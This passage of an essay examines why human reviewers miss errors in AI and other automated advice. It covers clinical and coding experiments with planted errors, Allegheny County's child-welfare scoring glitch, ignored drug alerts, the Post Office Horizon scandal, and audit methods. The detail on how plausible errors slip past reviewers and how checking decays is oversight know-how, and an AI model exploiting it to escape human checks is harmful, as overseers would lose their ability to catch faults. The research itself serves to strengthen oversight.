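| CORA right, physician wrong: physician ended up with the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
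| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage cannot truly support a wrong answer, but it can be about the right disease or drug without settling the question. Relying on the citations was still a sensible habit, though it failed when a wrong answer came with a passage that looked relevant. CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supportive citation, and on 66 percent of the others.

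The 35 percent figure comes from only 23 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read the passages more generously. Even so, the result complicates Byrnes and Robinson's point that an ethicist's reasons protect staff in a way that a verdict alone doesn't. Staff get that protection only if they can tell when a reason doesn't support the advice.

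Researchers can also test doctors by planting errors in the advice they receive. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for one such trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

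Doctors offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the difference on those cases was probably about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the rest. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the difference may have been even larger for those who read the flawed advice.

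That figure overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases. No group worked without access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from getting wrong advice and how much from lacking good advice.

An experiment on mammograms also compared right advice with wrong advice, but the same doctors received both. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

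| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had independent evidence because they could see the image themselves. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. An explanation from the software may not help. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, cite a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

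### What the software leaves out

The planted errors in these studies were mostly things a doctor could read and reject. Omissions are harder to notice because, as *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) points out, an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. The study tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the system, following its advice to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a necessary test.

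Some of these omissions may be less alarming than they sound. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway, and the grading program often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested.

The researchers also ran a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote treatment plans for six of the cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans. But the physicians who used GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and they left out many of its appropriate suggestions. Their plans also included some appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had missed. Adding all its suggestions to their plans would have raised their scores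 above GPT-5.4's.

Overall, these physicians made too little use of good advice, so "automation bias" describes their behavior poorly. The radiologists, by contrast, relied too much on bad advice. Both groups had trouble telling which advice deserved attention, and a doctor who ignores half of a program's recommendations is not necessarily good at spotting its mistakes.

### Confident reviewers of faulty code

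Programmers who check the work of an AI agent face a similar task, and researchers can record what they do step by step. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and the participant had to run a set of automatic checks before handing it in. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it passed the checks but contained a defect. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

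Participants readily spotted the failures that the checks exposed, but they repaired only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to repair the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more checking than was required. In 40 they examined something that the task's requirements gave them reason to examine, in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 they understood that evidence.

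One task was to add up a member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled payments. The agent's code did not subtract refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled payment would not. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75 percent of the time but the defect in another task only 8 percent of the time, so the average fix rate depends a lot on which defects the researchers chose.

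Programming skill made a difference, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, even for people who had used them every day. That gives hospitals a reason to doubt that nurses will learn a program's weaknesses just by using it.

### A glitch in a child-welfare office

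The best evidence that people do resist wrong scores comes from a working child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave the hotline a tool that scores each family from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely a child is to end up in care later or to be the subject of another call. Call workers use it to help decide whether to investigate. If the estimated risk of removal from home is high enough, the screen shows "mandatory", and a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

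A glitch made some of the tool's database queries return zeros, so it scored some families on incomplete histories. Other inputs were out of date or changed as the case developed. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017.

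Workers investigated 66 percent of all families marked "mandatory", the strongest recommendation. Among families whose correct score would not have triggered that label, they investigated 57 percent. They were therefore somewhat more likely to override a wrong flag than a right one, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, because the score was only one consideration.

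Workers did much better with scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose real score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. After visiting the families, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. Workers investigated families who should have been marked "mandatory" at about the same rate whatever score they saw.

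This is nearly the opposite of an error of omission, because the software failed to flag a family and the worker acted anyway. De-Arteaga and her colleagues give several likely reasons. The workers had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the tool had read them as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

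But workers can override a score without recognising that the software is broken. A worker who hears a neighbour describe a hungry child left alone overnight will send someone whether the screen shows 4 or 19. She need not conclude that the score is wrong, and if she does, she may attribute the error to information the tool could not have had. The tool displayed only the score, not its inputs. De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the glitch if they had seen those inputs, which implies that they did not discover it.

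The workers protected many children from the error by correcting many of the results, but their detection rate, which counts only errors that somebody reports, may still have been close to zero. This was far better for the families than if the workers had simply followed the scores, but the error remained, so the system would keep producing wrong scores.

### Alerts that staff click away

Evidence from hospitals also suggests that staff don't simply obey a system. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of the warnings. Common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

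Many of these overrides were right. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions, taken from the doctors who overrode them most, and judged 68 percent of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. A high override rate alone does not show whether doctors are using their judgment or have stopped looking at the warnings.

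Some users no longer read a system's alerts before dismissing them. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a survey in which 55 percent of doctors said they dismissed alerts without reading them, although 76 percent found alerts helpful. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains how false alerts can make dismissal a habit, so that doctors also miss the alerts that matter.

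Dismissal also does little to get a bad alert repaired. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, over the first half of 2023. One prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment if a patient's problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come in for something else. Nurses took no action on 98 percent of its 141,431 appearances. Other alerts appeared because a doctor had opened a record before the pharmacist had finished with it, and staff dismissed those just as often.

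The alert did not fool these nurses, yet it kept appearing at a steady rate for six months. Each dismissal was a little evidence of the fault, but somebody had to count the dismissals and ask the nurses why they had dismissed the alert. This fits the institutional view better than the authority argument. A true suicide warning would also have looked the same to a busy nurse as the thousands of useless ones.

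Staff do follow alerts they find relevant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns a warning that appears only for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63 percent. Acceptance ranged from 43 percent in rheumatology to 96 percent in emergency departments.

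Effort may partly explain why people accept a wrong mammogram rating and dismiss a correct drug warning, since in both cases it is easier to carry on without checking. Radiologists see the system's rating when they have to choose one themselves, so accepting it saves work. A drug warning interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, and accepting it means starting again.

### What makes an error noticeable

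The call workers and the physicians who used CORA differed most clearly in the independent information they had. The call workers had a conversation and a set of records that the tool had partly misread, while the physicians had a paragraph about an imaginary patient and instructions not to consult anything else. But information helps only if the reviewer can interpret it with some confidence, which the less experienced radiologists could not do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that the harder a recommendation is to verify, the more people defer to it.

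People are also more likely to notice an error if it looks odd. The people checking code caught the failures that came with a message but missed most of the others. A wrong answer from CORA was easy to resist unless it had a plausible citation. Doctors can use warnings that mark doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, with 72 physicians, in which scores rose by 7.6 points when the advice came with a traffic-light warning for each case and a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy.

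People who check carefully need time. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Part of the difference may be the time it took to make the repair. Still, five extra minutes on each of the invented hospital's 10,000 patients would add up to

10,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 833 hours a year

If the fault affects 1 percent of patients and the nurses catch every instance, they spend more than eight hours checking for each error they find. Hospitals are unlikely to ask for that. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who lack the time or mental capacity to check an output may rely on it anyway.

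The effect of requiring people to justify departing from a recommendation is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that organisations encourage over-reliance when they treat AI systems as authoritative, because staff conclude that checking is unnecessary. Dutch probation officers had to give reasons for disagreeing with OXREC, and their verdicts matched its label in 78 percent of cases. But the call workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject "mandatory" flags and still rejected a third of them. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors had to choose a reason from a list to override a blood-pressure alert, but a reason such as "will review chart" took almost no effort to select and explained little. They overrode the alert 742 times out of 1,243.

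These figures come from different jobs with different software, and none of the studies varied only the burden of departing from the system's recommendation. They do show that requiring people to justify a departure does not always make them comply.

### One case or many

Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time cannot spot every fault from the case she is reviewing. The table applies this point to faults from the invented hospital and real systems.

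| Fault | What one case can reveal | What many cases can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input error: age 38 typed for 83 | The mistake, if the screen shows the age | Little, because it affects one patient |
| Deployment bug with an odd result: a blood-test alert for eye drops | That the alert is wrong | How many patients it affects |
| Deployment bug with a plausible result: OXREC's swapped formulas | Almost nothing, unless someone recalculates the score | That predictions are too high for one group and too low for another |
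| Deployment bug that suppresses a reminder | Nothing, unless the doctor knows a reminder was due | That eligible patients get no reminder |
| Training-data gap: dialysis patients | A reason to doubt the score, if the nurse knows what dialysis implies | That more of them return than predicted |

Input errors are the easiest for a reviewer to catch alone, because she can compare the form with the patient. A small error in a constant, like OXREC's, is the hardest, because she can't detect it by examining one person, however carefully.

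The dialysis patients show how much the number of cases matters. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 5 percent chance that their real risk of returning is 35 percent instead of the 12 percent on her screen. One of them returns. By Bayes' rule, her suspicion should rise to

(0.05 × 0.35) / (0.05 × 0.35 + 0.95 × 0.12) = 0.13

or 13 percent. She has no good grounds to report a fault, because patients with a true risk of 12 percent return too. If she follows five dialysis patients and two return, the figure is still only 15 percent. But if someone puts together the records of all 50 patients and finds that 17 returned, the same calculation gives more than 99 percent.

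If ten nurses each see five of the patients, none of them has enough evidence to be confident, although together they have plenty. The fault could therefore last for years even if every nurse is alert. This weakens the authority argument for such faults, because nurses with complete freedom would still see only their own patients.

A larger set of records may not help reveal errors in ethical advice, because outcomes seldom show which decision was right. If a program wrongly recommends forcing drugs on a teenager, the best chance of finding the error is a nurse who thinks about the patient and sees that nobody can hold him down twice a day for the rest of his life. Byrnes and Robinson's worry about staff who no longer exercise their own judgment is strongest for this kind of error.

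### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments took an hour or two, while an entrenched error lasts for years. Errors were also far more frequent than in most working systems. Qazi and colleagues planted them in half the recommendations, and the mammogram study in 12 of 40. By contrast, a nurse at the invented hospital who handles 500 discharges a year would see about five affected patients in that time. Frequent errors may make participants suspicious, and so better at noticing errors than they would be at work. On the other hand, participants who are new to a program have had no chance to learn how it usually behaves.

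The coding study also differed in giving participants feedback. Halfway through, they learned how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 before. One participant said the results had made him suspect a trap. Doctors who did not make a home visit or prescribe a statin because of a bad score may never get such feedback.

The stakes also differ between experiments and real work. Another participant in the coding study saw no need for much effort because the tasks felt unimportant. De-Arteaga and her colleagues argue that call workers may likewise treat an invented call differently from a real allegation of abuse. Their study has the advantage of using real calls, but it could examine only a glitch that had been discovered. It also leaves open whether workers who start the job with the tool already in place would correct its scores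 as well as those who learned the job without it.

Most importantly for Byrnes and Robinson, participants in all the experiments were free to reject the advice. The researchers measured participants' answers, not whether they would report a fault. The results show that people often miss errors even when nothing obliges them to follow the advice. Whether binding authority makes them miss more remains untested. Researchers could find out by requiring half of a group of reviewers to follow every recommendation, then asking all of them privately which recommendations they believed were wrong.

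## How trust reduces checking, and less checking raises trust

The experiments on reviewers lasted an hour or two, but a nurse may use the same software for years, and how much the nurse checks can change in that time. Staff who rarely find a mistake come to trust the software and check less of its output. They then find even fewer mistakes, which seems to justify their trust. This feedback loop is like retraining on distorted records, but it works through people's attention instead of the data.

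### Fewer errors found, as many made

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the loop. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share that staff check, and d the chance that checking a wrong recommendation reveals the error. The share of all cases in which somebody sees an error is

errors seen = e × c × d

If staff report every error they recognise, c × d is the detection rate.

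Suppose the invented hospital's software is wrong in 2 percent of cases and a check catches 80 percent of those errors. When nurses check half of the cases, they catch an error in 0.8 percent of all cases. When they check one case in ten, they catch an error in only 0.16 percent. The table gives the numbers for 10,000 patients a year.

| Share checked | Wrong recommendations | Errors seen | Errors missed | Errors seen per 100 checks |
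|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 200 | 16 | 184 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 200 | 3 | 197 | 1.6 |

A manager who sees only the yearly count of errors might conclude that the supplier has greatly improved the software. Dividing that count by the number of checks would correct this, but few hospitals record each time a nurse glances at a chart. The last column can mislead too. If nurses get worse at recognising errors and d drops to 40 percent, they notice 0.8 errors per 100 checks, and the software again appears to have improved.

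The same quantities determine how long a fault goes unnoticed. If it affects a share q of cases, the expected number of cases until somebody first recognises it is

1 / (q × c × d)

If a fault affects one case in 500 and d is 80 percent, nurses who check half of the cases would need 1,250 cases to find it, or six and a half weeks at this hospital. Nurses who check 5 percent would need 12,500 cases, or fifteen months. If the wrong recommendations look plausible and a check reveals only one in twenty of them, nurses who check 5 percent would need 200,000 cases, or twenty years.

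A check has practically no chance of revealing some faults, so the amount of checking hardly matters for them. At the 2023 rate, Dutch probation officers would have used OXREC about 300,000 times in seven years, and none of them noticed that its formulas were swapped. A decline in checking does the most damage when only a careful look would reveal the fault.

### When a good record ends the checking

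A reviewer with limited time might check a recommendation only when

believed chance of an error × d × harm avoided > cost of checking

Say a check takes £4 worth of a nurse's time, and correcting a wrong recommendation avoids £500 worth of harm. If a check catches 80 percent of wrong recommendations (d = 0.8), checking is worthwhile when she believes that more than 1 percent of recommendations are wrong, because 0.01 × 0.8 × £500 = £4. In fact 2 percent are wrong, so she should check them all.

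But she doesn't know the true figure. Suppose her initial belief is as firm as if she had already seen 2 errors in 100 cases. She adds her own checks to that tally and counts every check that finds nothing as a correct recommendation. After 100 checks without an error, the tally stands at 2 in 200, or 1 percent, and she stops. The chance of such a run is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.8)^100 ≈ 0.20

One nurse in five would therefore stop after her first 100 checks. Others would stop after a longer run with few errors, bringing the total to about 35 percent, although checking was worthwhile all along. A nurse who by chance sees few errors early stops checking and gets no new evidence to correct her estimate, while one who sees many keeps checking, so her estimate moves towards the truth.

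Even a nurse who knows the true error rate may check too little, because she counts only the harm to the patient in front of her. If a fault would otherwise affect 100 more patients, discovering it is worth £50,000, and checking is worthwhile even if only one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong. Most of that benefit goes to other nurses' patients, who receive it only if she reports the fault.

This rule also suggests how binding authority could hide errors, a step that Byrnes and Robinson's argument needs. If a nurse must carry out a recommendation even after finding it wrong, checking it cannot protect that patient, so she has no reason to check unless a complaint might get the software changed. This prediction rests on an assumption about how people spend their effort, and a conscientious nurse might check anyway because she could not bear to take part in a mistake.

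### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Psychologists were studying this problem long before hospitals used AI. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) reviews research going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Drawing on studies of aviation, Bainbridge argued that automation increases the need for skilled human judgment while weakening that skill through disuse. Automation also turns people into passive monitors, a job they do poorly.

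Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people who had none. According to Qadir and Mumtaz, operators missed 55 percent of events when the automation failed. That is a high rate, but it doesn't show that the operators' attention declined as they gained experience with the aid.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this more directly in 1993. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very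 well regardless of the system's reliability. This fits the reviewer's rule, since a check is harder to justify when it takes attention away from other work. Nurses always have other work, but 20 minutes in a simulator is weak evidence about how they check a system over several years on a ward.

### Skills that fade without practice

People who leave a task to software may also become worse at doing it themselves, which would lower d. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported possible signs of this in 2025, from four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences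 between the patients may explain part of the drop.

If nurses' ability to recognise wrong recommendations fell in the same proportion, d would fall from 80 to 63 percent. The hospital would find 1.26 errors per 100 checks instead of 1.6 and might take the drop as a sign that the software had improved.

New staff may never learn the skill. Qadir and Mumtaz describe a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17 percent worse in exams without it. The same could happen to call workers in Allegheny County who started after the county introduced the scoring tool.

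### When silence counts as proof

Less checking raises trust when an institution takes the absence of known errors as evidence that there are none. The Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that there were no known cases in which the risk tools had led to harsher punishment, although nobody had looked for any. Services Australia's reviewers left the automatic cancellations out of their search for unlawful decisions because the agency assumed those cancellations were lawful.

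How strongly a lack of error reports indicates that the software is accurate depends on the share of cases nurses check (c) and the share of errors they recognise in those cases (d). At an error rate of 2 percent, the software makes 200 errors a year. If nurses check one case in ten and recognise 80 percent of the errors, they should file 16 reports a year, so a year without any would be strong evidence that the error rate is below 2 percent. If they check one case in 1,000 and recognise one error in ten, they should file an average of 0.02 reports a year, and a year without reports is 98 percent likely.

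### The Post Office and its Horizon accounts

From 1999, British post offices kept their accounts on a computer system called Horizon. It recorded shortfalls that subpostmasters, who manage local branches, could not explain. Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an 'outcome'* describes how the Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, often charged subpostmasters with theft or false accounting. The Post Office treated a Horizon shortfall much as other institutions treat a binding recommendation, although Horizon was bookkeeping software and made no recommendations.

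Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Convictions rose from about 8 a year to about 56. Subpostmasters might have become more dishonest, or the new system might have been exposing thefts that the old accounts had hidden. But the system might also have been reporting shortfalls that did not exist, and a sevenfold rise in convictions was a good reason to check.

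The Horizon case needs one more factor in the model, the chance r that the institution accepts a report as a possible software error:

errors acknowledged = e × c × d × r

Subpostmasters had strong reasons to check, so c was presumably high. But they could not readily see the effects of Horizon's bugs, as Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains, so d was low. When they insisted that the money had never gone missing, the Post Office blamed them instead of the software, so r was close to zero. A conviction could even make Horizon look better, because the files counted a wrongly convicted subpostmaster as a thief whom the system had helped to catch.

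Horizon is not a clean example of the loop, however, because the loop explains how a lack of visible errors can mislead people acting in good faith. Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that the public inquiry, chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, found that the Post Office's leaders should have realised Horizon had faults but "maintained the fiction" of flawless data. That finding supports the institutional view more than a theory of misplaced trust. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the remaining volumes of its report were still to come in July 2026, so its account of the scandal is incomplete.

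### The legal presumption that computers work

Until the turn of the century, section 69 of a 1984 Act required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted this requirement removed because prosecutions might fail on a technicality. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament agreed in 1999. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise.

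Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* criticises the mistaken belief behind this change, that operators can see most of a computer's errors. In the model's terms, the Law Commission assumed that d was close to one. If it were, a lack of complaints from operators would be good evidence that a system works.

A defendant can overturn the presumption with evidence of a fault. But subpostmasters had no means of getting such evidence, and Computer Weekly calls the challenge usually insurmountable, citing the trial of the subpostmaster Seema Misra as an example. Lee Castleton, who disputed Horizon's figures in a civil case, went bankrupt.

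The presumption's contribution to the convictions is less certain than many accounts suggest. Computer Weekly maintains that the Post Office relied on it. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that the journalist who wrote it has never known anyone to quote the presumption in a case involving a subpostmaster. They could both be right, because the presumption can influence a trial without anyone mentioning it, if prosecutors don't prepare evidence that the system works and defence lawyers don't think to ask for any. This influence is hard to measure because it doesn't appear in the court record.

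### The state of the law in late 2026

The government's consultation on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), ran from January to April 2025. Ministers had earlier objected that changing the presumption could impede prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, replied that evidence so pervasive should not be above the law, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

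In February 2026 several members of the Lords tried to restore section 69. In March they proposed a milder amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The amendment would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors could then have used undisputed phone records without calling an engineer.

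Lord Arbuthnot, one of its supporters, told the House that the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. He also quoted a letter in which she compared other countries' laws. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict process for authenticating such evidence. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice still functions in those countries.

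The amendment's sponsor withdrew it, trusting the minister to continue with the rules and with guidance for prosecutors. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without access to the system. The bill became the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) that spring. In June, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) changed the rules on matters such as support for witnesses and the sentencing of domestic abusers. The presumption still appeared to be in force in early December 2026.

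### What makes people check again

People can lose trust in software faster than they gained it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", which Qadir and Mumtaz summarise as people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make identical mistakes. When people see an error, they think further errors are more likely, so checking becomes worthwhile again.

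The loop can then run in reverse. If the nurses in the model go from checking 10 percent of cases back to checking 50 percent, the number of errors they see rises from 16 a year to 80, although the software has not gotten worse. A manager who interprets this as a sudden decline in the software may scrap a system that makes fewer mistakes than the nurses would make without it.

But people react this way only to errors they can see. If a program occasionally lists a newborn as a heavy smoker, staff have a reason to stay alert, and they may catch its subtler mistakes as well. They have no such reason if the program's only errors are scores that are wrong but plausible.

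In the Horizon case, it was mostly outsiders who revived doubts about the system. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, and that subpostmasters had formed an action group by September. Until then, a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall might have known only about their own branch. Seeing many such stories together made a common cause much more plausible.

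The Post Office resisted for another decade. In 2015 it sacked Second Sight, an independent firm of forensic investigators, and it spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. In December 2019, after 555 subpostmasters sued together, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in 2024. Railton's *We apologise unreservedly* puts the compensation at more than £1.2 billion for 9,100 people. For most of that decade, the Post Office tolerated a fault that others had pointed out, or at least refused to look for it.

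The Horizon scandal has not made the Post Office equally doubtful of its other software. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the disks became corrupted and the program was wrong. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office opposed the first appeal against a Capture conviction to reach the Court of Appeal. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that the Post Office was still contesting Capture appeals in June 2026, although an influential group had told it that the convictions were clearly unsafe.

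### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

The evidence for each part of the loop comes from different people doing different jobs. The simulator experiment concerns attention, the Polish study concerns skill, and the Dutch and Australian cases concern officials who wrongly took silence to mean that the systems were safe. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) find in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers typically study such risks in isolation. They propose a conceptual model of how misplaced trust, fading skills and unclear responsibility reinforce one another, but leave testing it to future work.

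Some evidence suggests the loop is not inevitable. In a study by De-Arteaga and her colleagues, call workers in Allegheny County still rejected a third of their tool's "mandatory" flags over about sixteen months of use. Distrust can reduce checking too, as when doctors dismiss drug warnings unread after too many false ones. People may therefore check a program most closely when it makes mistakes often enough to keep them alert but not so often that they stop reading its output.

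To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to follow the same staff for a year or more and measure their trust, how often they check, how many errors they recognise and how many the software makes. Trust and checking are fairly easy to measure, since a hospital can survey its nurses and log whether they open a patient's chart before accepting a score. The true number of errors is harder to measure because it includes errors nobody noticed. The Allegheny glitch is useful because researchers could recalculate the correct scores afterwards. With such data, they could compare the early months with later ones to see whether workers followed wrong scores more often as they got used to the tool.

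## Checks that find errors sooner

Nurses who come to trust their software may check it less. Checks that run automatically or on fixed dates avoid this problem because they happen whether or not anyone suspects an error. Byrnes and Robinson doubt that such checks are affordable, since they expect expert review to cost as much as the software saves. Mullainathan's argument implies that checks are cheap once auditors have access to the data. On the institutional view, cost matters less than whether someone is required to run the check and act on the result.

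### Comparing the code with the published rule

A programmer can write a rule a second time from its published description, run both versions on invented cases and look for differences. The Dutch inspectors tested OXREC in this way on all 2.9 million combinations of answers. If each calculation takes a thousandth of a second, running both versions takes

2 × 2,900,000 / 1,000 = 5,800 seconds

or a little over an hour and a half. The main cost is the programmer's time, probably a few days for a formula like OXREC's.

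Invented cases can include rare combinations that a sample of real people would miss, and a few can be enough. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that none of OXREC's risk estimates was exactly right. Some of the errors rounded to zero, but a handful of invented people would probably still have revealed a problem.

This check catches mistakes in the coded rule but not in the data that reach it. The heart-risk calculator in SystmOne would have passed, because its formula was correct and the errors arose when the software filled in the form. A tester has to enter invented patients into the record system and let the software fetch their details to catch those errors. The check also misses training-data gaps, since a perfect copy of a formula fitted to Swedish prisoners has the same gap as the original.

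Many benefit rules have no published formula, so testers have to work from the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a project that encoded family-benefit rules in Catala, a programming language for legislation. The results matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another encoding. But testers usually check results against the administration's own code, a calculator or other encodings, so they can miss a mistake the agency itself has made. Australia's cancellation software, for example, could have passed a test against its department's business rules while breaking the law.

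A test also has to use the current version of the law, which was the difficulty in Australia. None of the 61 studies reviewed in the 2026 paper both identifies which version of a law applies and turns that version into code.

Testers who don't know the right answer can still compare related cases. If a taxpayer's bill goes up when only their deductible expenses have increased, the software almost certainly contains a mistake. Whichever method they use, testers need to repeat it after every change, as the Dutch inspectors recommend, because a repair can introduce a new fault.

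### Reviewing a sample of cases

In a blind review, an expert decides a case without seeing the software's recommendation, and somebody then compares the two. If a fault makes the recommendation wrong in a share q of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include at least one wrong recommendation is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a fault that affects one case in 500, a 95 percent chance requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 ≈ 1,497 cases

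If reviewers sample only the affected type of case, where 60 percent of recommendations are wrong, the chance that all n recommendations they check are right is 0.4ⁿ. That is 6.4 percent for three cases and 2.6 percent for four, so four cases are enough to give reviewers at least a 95 percent chance of finding an error.

Reviewers also have to recognise the error. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants repaired only about 40 percent of the silent defects. The last column of the table assumes that reviewers do no better than that.

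| Cases reviewed | Needed if reviewers recognise every error | Needed if they recognise 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Random, fault affects 1 in 100 | 299 | 748 |
| Random, fault affects 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 3,744 |
| Affected type only, 60% wrong | 4 | 11 |

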